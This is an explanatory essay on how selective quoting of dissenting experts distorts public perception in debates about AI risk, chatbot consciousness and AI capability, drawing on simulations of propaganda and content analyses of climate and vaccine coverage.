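# Selective citation of expert dissent in debates about AI

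## What selective citation of dissent is

Selective citation of dissent means quoting experts who disagree with their colleagues, because their disagreement suits a story, without showing how many colleagues share their view. Even if the quotation is accurate and the expert is eminent, the reader can't tell whether the view is common or rare. Every side in debates about artificial intelligence does this, including people who expect catastrophe and people who dismiss the idea, as well as people who suspect that chatbots have feelings and people who are sure they don't.

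In a typical case from May 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote an op-ed suggesting that Claude, a chatbot from the company Anthropic, may be conscious. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026), an article by Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss about the op-ed, had a headline that continued "One Famous Scientist Says It Could Be". Further down, Koplin and Moss write, "Most experts deny that AI chatbots are conscious". Those words link to a journal paper, but the sentence gives no figure, so a reader can't tell whether "most" means 55 percent or 99, or which experts they mean, though they do report that roughly one in three chatbot users has thought that their chatbot might be conscious.

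Koplin and Moss were not dishonest. They note that Dawkins was not certain, and they explain why a chatbot's manner is poor evidence of an inner life (programmers steer a text predictor into the role of a helpful assistant, and could just as well have made it play a squirrel). TechRadar, covering the same story, wrote that "most researchers who study AI or consciousness" don't believe today's chatbots are conscious, also without giving a figure. Six months later, Sandle (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*, introduced the subject with a famous sceptic, the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots. One famous person's opinion, on either side, is little evidence of what the field thinks.

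### Selection, balance and lying

A claim about "most experts" depends on its *reference population*, the group of experts it is about, such as authors at leading machine-learning conferences or the staff of AI companies. *Dissent* is a view that differs from the one most of the reference population holds on the same question. *Selective citation* is quoting experts or findings because they support a conclusion, without showing how typical they are. Showing how typical they are matters most, because no writer can quote everyone. Selection becomes a problem when readers can't tell how the quoted expert's view compares with the views of the rest of the group.

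Dawkins may not qualify as a dissenting expert. *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026), a blog post, describes his op-ed as a scholar's venture into a topic "in which he lacks specific expertise". If that is right, he is outside the group of experts being counted. Climate debates have produced cruder examples of non-experts being counted as experts. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which purported to refute the scientific consensus on climate change. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied signing it.

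People often confuse selective citation with *false balance*, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) starts with a 2018 BBC local radio programme. The station invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, a known climate change denier. Read refused, and a virologist took his place. A listener who knew nothing else could easily have assumed that the two guests represented an evenly divided profession.

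Unlike false balance, selective citation doesn't require two sides or a question on which most experts agree. In September 2026, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* put nine AI experts under one headline, all warning that AI could kill everyone very soon, and presented no second side. An editor can also cite selectively on a question that divides a profession evenly, by calling only experts on one side. According to *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay on science reporting, false balance usually comes from "a concerted attempt to avoid bias", whereas selective citation, by definition, starts from a conclusion that somebody wants to support.

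Selective citation differs from lying, which is asserting what one believes to be false. A selective writer may check every quotation and still leave readers with a false belief. Terzian explains how this happens with balanced reports through *implicature*, philosophers' term for what a speaker conveys without stating it. Audiences assume that a reporter has told them what matters, and they infer the rest.

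Terzian also gives a case where the filling-in is reasonable. Someone finds an unsigned painting among a late grandmother's belongings and takes it to an art history department. The department's only two painting experts disagree about whether it is an original, so it makes sense for the owner to stay undecided. But the owner has heard from every painting expert in the department, while a newspaper reader has heard only from the experts the reporter called, and often has no other evidence about what the field thinks. Terzian argues that the reader's mistake is predictable, and that news organisations that trigger it therefore deserve blame. The argument seems to apply to a lone dissenter too, though with less force, because a reader who sees "one famous scientist" in a headline has at least been warned that the view is one person's.

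Avoiding selective citation doesn't require leaving minority views out. *Weight-of-evidence reporting* means reporting a dispute together with a statement of where most evidence and most experts stand. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, takes the idea from the communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody and gives a simple example in which a writer quotes two opposing experts, then adds that a large majority of the field supports the first and that the second belongs to a small minority. According to *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, this approach, done properly, avoids overestimating positions with little evidence behind them while still acknowledging that contrasting positions exist. Minority views are also sometimes right. TIME's profile *Yann LeCun* reports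 that people mocked the computer scientist's ideas about artificial neural networks for decades before those ideas became the foundation of generative AI.

### Ten invented experts

What a selective quotation hides is the *expert distribution*: how the answers of a defined group of experts to a defined question are spread, including the middle, the extremes and the undecided. A small example shows how much there is to hide. Suppose ten experts each say how likely it is, in percent, that AI will cause a catastrophe. (These ten do not exist.) Their answers, in order, are

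0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25, 100.

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. With ten people, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which are both 5 percent. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 158 divided by 10, or 15.8 percent. A *share* is the fraction of people whose answers are above, below or exactly at a chosen value. Four in ten say at least 10 percent and two in ten say zero, and a headline could report any of these figures.

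| Headline | Figure behind it |
|---|---|
| Typical expert sees a 5 percent chance of AI catastrophe | Median |
| Experts put the risk of AI catastrophe at almost 16 percent on average | Mean |
| Four in ten experts see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe | Share at 10 or above |
| One expert in five sees no risk of catastrophe at all | Share at zero |

All four are true, but someone who read them in four different newspapers would probably conclude that the surveys contradicted each other or that one newspaper had made up its number.

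One expert's answer of 100 accounts for most of the gap between the median of 5 and the mean of 15.8. Without that answer, the mean drops to 6.4 and the median stays at 5. Eight of the ten experts answered below the mean, so it describes the typical expert badly. It is more useful to someone who doesn't know which of the ten to trust and wants to weight them equally. Extreme answers barely affect the median, which is good if those answers are careless but bad if the experts who gave them know something the others don't.

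Shares have their own trap, because somebody has to choose the line. Six of these ten experts put the risk at 5 percent or more. Six of them also put it at 5 percent or less. (Two sit exactly on 5, and both headlines get to count them.)

Quoting individuals leaves even more room for selection. A writer who interviews three of the ten can get an average anywhere from a third of a percent to 45 percent, depending on which three. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Tom's Hardware made that the headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, attributed to a safety researcher. The headline is accurate, but it reports one person's estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's estimate beside 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning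 AI pioneer, as high as 20 from Elon Musk, and 25 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The article includes nobody with a low estimate. The estimates also don't all measure the same risk, since Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

A year earlier, the selection had leaned the other way. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* that The Conversation had asked five experts and three said no. A single different invitation could have reversed that majority, so the result is less like a poll than it sounds.

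### Who counts as the dissenter

Much of the worry about false balance developed around climate change, where dissenters are easy to identify. It is settled fact that humans are warming the planet, and researchers usually put expert agreement on this at around 97 percent. The disputed questions about AI, by contrast, are partly forecasts of unprecedented events and partly philosophy. Surveys can still show what experts think, but on questions like these, expert opinion is much weaker evidence about who is right. A reporter who wants to follow Dunwoody's advice can find out where most experts stand, if someone has surveyed them properly, and may still be unable to say where most of the evidence lies.

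An expert's credentials don't show whether their view is a dissenting one. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton gives the extinction figure above, while TIME reported that LeCun has called existential fears about AI "preposterous". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, names these three laureates and Ilya Sutskever as prominent experts whose outlooks range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic, but four people of that standing can't show which outlook is unusual.

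The wording of a question can decide which experts count as dissenters, even if none of them changes their mind. If the ten invented experts are asked whether the risk is at least 10 percent, six say no, so the four who say yes are the dissenters. If they are asked whether the risk is above zero, eight say yes, and the dissenters are the two who put it at zero.

The choice of population can also affect whether a view looks like dissent. If the five lowest answers came from universities and the five highest from AI companies, the university median would be 1 percent and the company median 10 percent. An expert who said 10 percent would be more worried than anyone in the university group but typical of the company group. A writer who names neither group could accurately use whichever description helps. It is therefore premature to call any view on AI a minority view before someone has asked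 a defined group a defined question.

### The three debates

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People in the field often give their view of it as one number, "p(doom)", the probability of doom. The feared causes include people using AI to build weapons and AI systems escaping human control. The best-known collective document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, calls for reducing that risk to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center presents the signatories as "a historic coalition of experts". The sentence they signed contains no probability, so the invented expert who puts the risk at 1 percent could sign it alongside the one who puts it at 100. Other experts are sceptical of research on such risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential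 Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes an online argument that has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

The consciousness debate concerns *phenomenal consciousness*, or subjective experience, which means there is something it is like to be the system in question. A single paper can supply quotations to both camps. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) judged it "somewhat unlikely" that the language models of the time were conscious, since they lacked several things that mainstream theories require, such as unified agency and a global workspace (roughly, a shared stage that makes information available to the whole system). He also argued that people should take seriously the possibility of conscious successors before long. A headline that reported only one of these conclusions would be accurate but misleading. Specialists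 still disagree, and 50 commentaries accompanied the neuroscientist Anil Seth's long article on conscious AI in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) complains that excellent scientists and philosophers declare that of course AI is not conscious, or that it probably already is. He finds both claims dubious. This third position is hard to fit in a headline, and stories built around two opposing quotations tend to omit it.

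The third debate is about what AI can do, now and soon, and especially about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. LeCun is often quoted here too. TechSpot reported that he called the idea that AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity "complete B.S." and doubted that language models like those of the time would lead to AGI. Unlike claims about consciousness, many claims about capability can be tested against events, sometimes quickly. Fleming, writing on 1 December 2026, pointed to "staggering advances in mathematics in the past few weeks". A remark about what AI cannot do may therefore have been fair when it was made but a poor guide to the systems in use when someone reads it. A writer who repeats the remark without its date has cited selectively, even if the quotation is accurate.

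## Models of how selected true reports mislead

### What one quotation is worth

In a field of 20,000 researchers, there are 200 dissenters if 1 percent reject what the rest believe, and 8,000 if 40 percent do. A writer who wants to quote a dissenter will find one in either case, though a little sooner in the second, and the published article will read the same.

Statisticians measure how well a piece of evidence separates two hypotheses with a *likelihood ratio*: the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is. A determined writer is almost certain to find a dissenter under both hypotheses here, so the ratio is about 1, and the quotation gives a reader no reason to prefer 40 percent over 1 percent. (It does rule out the hypothesis that nobody dissents, but few readers will have believed that.)

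Now suppose the writer picks four experts by lot, and two of them turn out to dissent. There are six ways to choose which two of the four, so the probability of this result is

6 × 0.40² × 0.60² = 0.3456 if 40 percent of the field dissents, and

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² = 0.000588 if 1 percent does.

Dividing the larger number by the smaller gives about 588, so the two dissenters' statements now favour the 40 percent hypothesis by about 588 to 1, even if they are exactly what a selective writer would have printed. A reader who began by thinking the 1 percent hypothesis a hundred times more likely should now think the 40 percent hypothesis almost six times more likely.

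If four experts are sampled at random and two dissent, the result favours the hypothesis that 40 percent of the field dissents over the hypothesis that 1 percent does by about 588 to 1. The ratio is much smaller if dissenters are ten times as willing as their colleagues to talk to a reporter. They then make up about 9 percent of the people who answer when 1 percent of the field dissents, and about 87 percent when 40 percent does. Two dissenters among four people who answered would favour the 40 percent hypothesis by less than 2 to 1.

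A writer could recover some of the lost information by saying how many experts they contacted to find a dissenter. If a reporter phones experts at random until one dissents, a dissenter on the first call favours the hypothesis that 40 percent of experts dissent over the hypothesis that 1 percent do, by 40 to 1. But if the first dissenter is on the ninth call or later, the result favours the 1 percent hypothesis.

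*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. If the reporter chose those three flips without looking at the results, each heads doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. Starting from even odds, that gives 8 to 1, or a probability of about 0.89. But if the reporter mentions every heads and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is about 0.06. Readers who know the reporter's rule get the right answer in both cases, but those who assume the wrong rule can be very confident in a false conclusion. The essay therefore says that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind" and recommends being open about how one selects what to report.

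Readers can learn from a selective source if they know how it selects. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) described a clever arguer who states only the truths that help one side. In the discussion under the essay, he added that a listener's confidence should rise while the arguer keeps producing points and drop sharply when the arguer stops, since stopping means there are no more. Similarly, if a magazine known for seeking out dissenters finds only one retired chemist, the reader learns something about how many there were to find.

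### A propagandist who never lies

Readers usually don't know how the reports they see were selected. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner built a computer simulation in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) to find out how far selection can mislead such readers. They had the tobacco industry's campaign in mind, but nothing in the simulation is specific to tobacco.

A group of scientists is comparing two options, which could be an old treatment and a new one. Option A works half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B works slightly more often, say 55 percent of the time, but the scientists know only that B is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Policymakers also want to know which option is better. They run no experiments, and they start out sceptical of B. Each round then goes like this:

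1. Every scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it a fixed number of times. Scientists who prefer A stick with A, and learn nothing new about B.
2. The scientists share their results with their neighbours in the network, and all of them update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.
3. Each policymaker hears the results of some of the scientists and updates in the same way.
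4. A propagandist looks through every scientist's results, picks out the ones in which B happened to do badly, and sends only those to all the policymakers.

Over a wide range of settings, the scientists became nearly certain that B was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse, even though nobody had faked a result and the scientists had shared all of their results.

If 20 scientists each test B ten times a round, and B's true success rate is 55 percent, B will succeed fewer than five times in about a quarter of the studies. That gives the propagandist about five misleading studies a round. The average study is only weak evidence for B, because it has 5.5 successes, just 0.5 above five. The average misleading study has about 3.5 successes, which is 1.5 below five, so it is three times as strong in the wrong direction. A policymaker would have to listen to 16 of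 the 20 scientists to cancel out the propagandist. Larger studies change these numbers dramatically.

| Trials per study | Studies that wrongly favour A | Scientists a policymaker must hear, out of 20, to offset the propagandist |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | 16 |
| 100 | 13 percent | 2 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1 percent | 1 |

Small studies help the propagandist because dividing the same number of trials into smaller studies produces more misleading results by chance, and the propagandist can choose which results to share. Weatherall and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a version of their model in which the propagandist pays for the research. A propagandist with a budget for 1,000 trials could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the failures, about 450 of them, so that B seems never to work. A single study with 1,000 trials would almost certainly have favoured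 B, leaving the propagandist with nothing to publish. A quoted expert is comparable to one of the smallest studies.

The strategy also works better when B's advantage is slight and when policymakers listen to few scientists. A larger field can make things worse. If a policymaker has time for only five scientists, adding a hundred more doesn't help the policymaker, but it gives the propagandist a hundred more chances of finding a fluke result. Longer debates can also do harm. If the propagandist influences policymakers more than the scientists do, every extra round moves the policymakers further from the truth. Earlier work on similar networks had found that scientists themselves often do better when they take longer to agree, because they are less likely to settle early on the wrong answer.

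Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist with a journalist, the policymakers' only source, who reported one result for each side every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported every result. They never did better with one result from each side than with two results picked at random.

The policymakers in the model are rather gullible. They treat whatever the propagandist sends as an ordinary sample, and they can count the same misleading study twice, once from the scientist who ran it and again from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker, though the pattern was similar. They accept that a simulation can't prove that the tobacco campaign worked this way, but it does establish that selection is enough to produce the effect without any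 fraud or bad science.

### A minority that ignores the evidence

*Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) simulates a debate about climate change in which contrarians talk with the scientists, which the propagandist in the previous simulation never does. The simulated scientists, contrarians and members of the public all start by giving climate change a probability of 1 percent.

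The simulation uses real global temperatures from 1950 to 2017. Each year, scientists and contrarians add the new temperature to the ones they remember and fit a straight line through them. The scientists typically remember 15 years and the contrarians three. Each of them then turns the slope of the line into a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = 10^(slope − bias)

The bias is zero for scientists and 0.015 for contrarians. Multiplying the old odds on climate change by this ratio gives the new odds. After each year, scientists and contrarians hold five rounds of conversation, telling one another their slopes and updating again. Members of the public never look at temperatures and hear only what the others conclude from them.

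A warming trend of 0.02 degrees a year multiplies an unbiased scientist's odds in favor of warming by about 1.05 at each update. At six updates a year, the scientist goes from 1 percent to 99 percent confidence in about 33 years. With the contrarians' bias, the multiplier falls to about 1.01 and the same change takes more than 130 years. Contrarians count a trend below 0.015 degrees a year as evidence against warming.

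Without contrarians, the scientists were virtually certain by around 2000, even when they remembered only three years at a time. Looking at short stretches of data was therefore not enough to sustain doubt, and only agents with a built-in bias stayed unconvinced. Lewandowsky and colleagues then made 3, 10 or 20 percent of the scientific community contrarian and varied how often the contrarians spoke. The scientists always agreed eventually, but later than without contrarians in every case except the mildest, in which contrarians made up 3 percent of the community and did 3 percent of the speaking.

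The public was more vulnerable. Even when 20 percent of the community was contrarian, the public was eventually convinced as long as contrarians' share of the messages did not exceed their share of the community. It could remain unconvinced only when they sent more than that, especially when they sent half. So how often a reporter includes dissenters matters more than whether the reporter includes them at all.

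The timing of the simulation's results is less trustworthy than their direction. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated public accepted climate change far later than real Americans did. They also chose the bias to keep contrarians unconvinced, so the simulation can't explain why real people stay unconvinced.

### Voices that are not independent

In those five yearly conversations, scientists with the same data and the same memory all calculate the same slope, yet the listener counts it as new evidence each time a colleague repeats it. Real readers can make the same mistake with experts.

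The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued against simply counting experts, because some may only repeat what others say. If an expert endorses a true claim 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time, one endorsement favours the claim by 4 to 1. Three experts who reached the same view independently favour it by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. But if two of them repeat whatever the third says, they would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so the evidence is still only 4 to 1. Goldman's example was a guru with slavish followers, whose number does not affect the guru's credibility.

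A second expert's opinion can add evidence without being completely independent of the first, as long as the second expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. For example, someone who reads a colleague's argument, looks hard for flaws and finds none has added evidence.

Other philosophers have disputed when another expert's agreement counts as further evidence. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but says that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Coady's view has some intuitive support, since people who choose their guru carefully have exercised some judgment, and their choice might be evidence that the guru is worth listening to. Zach Barnett asks instead whether one should have expected the experts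 to agree. If anyone could have predicted with certainty that twenty thinkers would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is only as much evidence as the belief of one of them would be alone.

Goldman's point is about how much evidence the number of dissenters provides about who is right. It doesn't change the sampling calculation, which was about how many experts dissent. If 40 percent of a field dissents because one influential professor trained all the dissenters, 40 percent is the correct figure to report, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The same goes for a 99 percent majority who all rely on the same three papers, or for an open letter, where hundreds of people may sign a text that a few wrote.

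### How well the models fit AI

Debates about AI have no single propagandist, but selective reporting can mislead without one. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) simulates journalists who report events accurately but choose only those far from what the public considers normal. In the paper's strictest setting, they leave out the most ordinary 87 percent of events. If the public's idea of normal matches the real average, readers then come to believe that the variance (a standard measure of spread) is almost four times its true size. An editor who prints AI risk estimates of 0 and 100 percent but omits all the estimates of 5 percent is doing much the same thing.

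Selected true reports mislead readers more if they have *confirmation bias*, which in this simulation means that they tend to ignore reports far from what they already believe. Readers who started on opposite sides moved to opposite extremes, and even readers who started with identical beliefs could do so, depending on which reports reached them first. Exaggerated reports also gave readers false beliefs, but unlike true reports of extreme cases, they did not split the audience. So if some outlets quote only experts who expect catastrophe and others quote only experts who dismiss it, there is little reason to hope that their effects will cancel out.

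Social pressure can also affect which facts people report. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a city whose residents risk punishment if they mention more than one fact that helps the rival faction for every three that help their own. They stay within this limit without lying, but the rival faction's facts come up a third as often as they should. It is easy to imagine different limits for the staff of an AI company and the staff of a group campaigning against AI, though the essay's author warns readers to be sceptical of such made-up assumptions.

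Industry funding can have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* how a company can fund researchers whose sincere views already suit it, without interfering in their work. These researchers' careers prosper, and their views become more prominent than they would otherwise have been. Scientists inside the companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer from leaked documents, mostly about social media, that much unfavourable research stays hidden. If the same is true of AI companies, outsiders are missing evidence from some of the people best placed to study the systems.

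The bigger difference between the models and AI is that the simulations contain a right answer that keeps producing data. Option B keeps working 55 percent of the time, and the thermometers keep recording warming. Lewandowsky and colleagues think their simulated scientists held out because they could always go back to the temperature record. Other theoretical work had suggested that a committed minority of 10 percent can reverse a majority's opinion, and experiments had put the figure at around 25 percent. There is no such record for human extinction, which can't happen in repeated trials, or for phenomenal consciousness, which has no agreed measure. It can be inferred from the models, though nobody has observed it, that experts on these questions may be easier for a persistent minority to sway than the simulated climate scientists were, whichever way the minority leans.

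No one can yet say, either, which AI experts should be assigned the bias term. Lewandowsky and colleagues could assign it to the contrarians because the evidence had already shown that they were wrong. A modeller who assigned it to experts who expect an AI catastrophe, or to those who dismiss the possibility, would be assuming that those experts are wrong.

Claims about what AI can do fit the models better because they can be tested, although option B's success rate would have to rise every few months to reflect how quickly AI improves.

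## Studies of climate and health coverage

One of the simulated journalists reported a result for each side every round because it was programmed to. To learn what real journalists do, researchers have to count examples in published articles, usually through *content analysis*. They collect articles, write rules for sorting them into categories, and have people read and sort each one. The best-known analyses of how reporters treat dissenting experts cover climate change and vaccines.

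### Counting balanced articles

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched four leading American newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*) for news stories from 1988 to 2002 that used the phrase "global warming". Leaving out opinion pieces and letters, they found 3,543 stories and drew a random sample of 636. They then took the 340 that dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming and sorted them by how they treated the question.

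| Treatment of the claim that humans contribute to warming | Share of the 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Only the case for it | 5.9 percent |
| Both sides, with the emphasis on the case for it | 35.3 percent |
| Both sides, with roughly equal attention | 52.6 percent |
| Both sides, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.2 percent |

Boykoff and Boykoff compared the coverage with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC held that humans were contributing to global warming, so they judged the second row closest to the science. That row is also the most like weight-of-evidence reporting. They counted the third row as biased, even if the reporters meant to be fair. In one such story, from 1995, the *Washington Post* reported the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, and then quoted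 the weather forecaster Piers Corbyn. Corbyn predicted that by 2000 the greenhouse theory would "probably be regarded as the biggest scientific gaffe of the century".

The famous 53 percent is a share of the 340 relevant articles. As a share of all 636, it comes to 28 percent.

Boykoff and Boykoff also sorted 367 articles by how they covered responses to warming, and found that 78 percent gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. They called this bias too, because the scientists they used as their standard wanted immediate mandatory action. The Inkstain blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that climate coverage had a false balance problem but objects that the paper conflates what the science says with what people should do about it. The objection seems right. Physicists can establish that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but whether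 a government should force companies to emit less also depends on costs and on what voters value. The 78 percent is therefore much weaker evidence of bias than the 53 percent.

Neither figure reliably describes the press today. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people read each article. After setting aside 2,194 articles that took no view on what causes climate change, the team classified 2,397 of the remaining 2,662, or 90 percent, as accurate, meaning that they presented humans as a significant cause. Only 150 gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 113 treated the human contribution as negligible.

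The two studies aren't perfectly comparable. Only the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* appear in both. McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, whose writers rarely try for balance, and they worded their categories differently. As an example of accurate coverage, they cite a *New York Times* report on a senator's plans for a climate bill, which took for granted that cutting emissions would help. Boykoff and Boykoff might have put an article like that in their top row, or left it out of the 340 altogether. But the change is too large for sorting rules to explain much of it. Balanced articles fell from 28 percent to 3 percent of everything sampled, relevant or not.

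Some newspapers were well below the average. At Canada's *National Post*, 71 percent of the relevant articles were accurate, and the rates at Sydney's *Daily Telegraph* and London's *Daily Mail* were about the same, compared with 97 percent at the *Toronto Star*. Accuracy was lowest in 2010, just after hackers had published climate scientists' emails. "Accurate" refers only to what an article said about the causes of climate change. McAllister and colleagues cite other research which found that opponents of climate policy had moved from denying the science to arguing for delay, a shift this coding rule can't detect.

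They also found that the 2004 paper had been cited 808 times since 2016, often as evidence that balanced coverage was still a problem, though the newest article it analyzed dated from 2002. The press had changed since then, so researchers who cited the paper this way were relying on an outdated figure.

The equivalent figures for vaccines come from Christopher Clarke, then at Cornell University. In 1998 the British physician Andrew Wakefield published a paper in the medical journal *The Lancet* suggesting a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Few scientists ever took the idea seriously, and *The Lancet* later retracted the paper. Clarke analysed coverage in elite British and American newspapers from 1998 to 2006. He judged it against the scientific consensus that there was no link, according to the abstract of a conference talk on the work, *Questions of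 Accuracy and Balance* (2008). According to *Sticking with the truth* (2013), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, 60 percent of the British articles and 49 percent of the American ones were balanced.

These numbers are close to Boykoff and Boykoff's 53 percent, but they measure something different. Clarke counted an article as balanced if it mentioned both views or neither, and an article that mentions neither can hardly suggest that experts are divided. The one-sided articles are more informative. British reporters who gave only one view more often gave the claim that the vaccine causes autism, while American reporters more often gave the denial. Balance was therefore not the only problem in British coverage, because some newspapers had sided with the false claim.

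### Counting people

In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) followed named individuals instead of sorting articles. They searched about 100,000 online and print articles from 2000 to 2016 for the names of 386 *contrarians*, people who publicly reject mainstream climate science, and the 386 scientists whose climate papers were cited most. They drew the contrarians from speakers at conferences held by the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science; lead authors of a 2015 report produced with Heartland; and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that documents climate disinformation.

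Contrarians appeared in 49 percent more articles. Petersen and colleagues then repeated the count for 30 mainstream outlets, such as the *Guardian*, Reuters and Fox News. They also repeated it for the 224 contrarians who had published at least one climate paper, comparing them with the 224 most-cited scientists.

| People and outlets compared | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Who appeared more |
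|---|---|---|---|
| All 386 in each group, all outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians, by 49 percent |
| All 386 in each group, mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians, by under 1 percent |
| 224 published people in each group, all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians, by 5 percent |
| 224 published people in each group, mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists, by 38 percent |

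(The paper puts the third gap at 1 percent, but its own article counts make it 5.)

Contrarians appeared in 8,542 more articles than scientists overall, but the difference in the 30 mainstream outlets was only 19. The rest of the gap came from sources such as blogs and small news sites. Much of the gap also came from contrarians who aren't scientists. About 9,400 of the contrarians' articles featured only those outside the 224 with a climate paper, a group that included politicians and business people. By comparison, about 1,600 of the scientists' articles featured only the 162 less-cited scientists.

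The university titled its press release *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows*, and the news agency AFP titled its story *Climate deniers get more media play than scientists* (2019). The AFP headline is true of the first row of the table, but the opposite headline would be true of the last row. AFP also reported that Facebook and Twitter had made the imbalance worse, but the data behind the count contained no social media posts.

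Petersen and colleagues find even equal coverage troubling, because the 224 scientists had 7.6 times as many citations as the 224 published contrarians. They suggest that mainstream outlets may have covered the two groups equally because reporters were looking for balance. Their review of 2,256 articles from six large news organisations gives this only modest support, since only about 7 percent of the articles included people from both lists (12 percent at the *Wall Street Journal*). The share of articles that included both sides is probably higher, since a reporter could have paired a contrarian with one of the thousands of scientists not on the list.

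Those missing scientists are a bigger problem for the 49 percent figure. People get onto a list of conference speakers and publicly profiled contrarians mostly by speaking in public, while highly cited scientists get onto theirs by writing papers, and many of them rarely talk to reporters. This is presumably why the median scientist appeared in 5 articles and the median contrarian in 22.5. The comparison also leaves out about 50,000 other climate researchers in the same publication database. So the 49 percent figure can't show what share of climate coverage went to contrarians. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge part of this, and also that they counted articles that dismissed a contrarian the same way as articles that deferred to one.

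The loudest complaints were about the labels. *The latest travesty in ‘consensus enforcement’* (Curry, 2019) is a reply by a climate scientist who was on the list. Curry objects to putting scientists, journalists and politicians in one group, and to letting DeSmog, which Curry calls partisan, decide which scientists belong there. The hardest listing to defend is that of Scott Denning. According to Curry, Denning strongly supports the IPCC's position and had gone to an early Heartland conference to argue for it, so he may have been listed as a contrarian for attending an event where he argued against contrarians.

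Mislabelling one scientist, Denning, would barely change a total of 26,072 articles, and the 224-person comparisons already exclude most of the politicians. But the rule that included him selected people by where they had spoken, and nobody checked what each of them believed. Petersen and colleagues say that assessing individual positions wasn't feasible, and that they didn't distinguish people who deny warming from people who accept it but expect less harm.

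Critics also disliked the advice that came with the numbers. In the press release, as Curry quotes it, Petersen said "it's time to stop giving these people visibility". Wood called this censorship in *Nature Communications Creates a Scientist Blacklist*, a letter to the journal on behalf of the National Association of Scholars. The advice doesn't follow from the count, because an editor could accept every number in the table and still think the remedy was to tell readers how few scientists agree with the person quoted.

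### How the second side got into the story

Boykoff and Boykoff blame the norm of balance. They quote Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". A reporter on deadline who can't work out which scientist is right can still quote one from each side. This explanation is plausible, but Boykoff and Boykoff didn't interview any reporters, and they list such interviews as work for others.

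Boykoff and Boykoff's own dates suggest that the norm of balance can't fully explain the coverage. Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 emphasised the human contribution to global warming, and balanced stories became common only in 1990, though the norm was presumably older than that. By their account, the available sources had changed. A small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople had become prominent, and government officials, who often used the sceptics' findings, had overtaken scientists as the sources that reporters cited most. When an administration disputes the science, political reporters can quote it as the opposing side.

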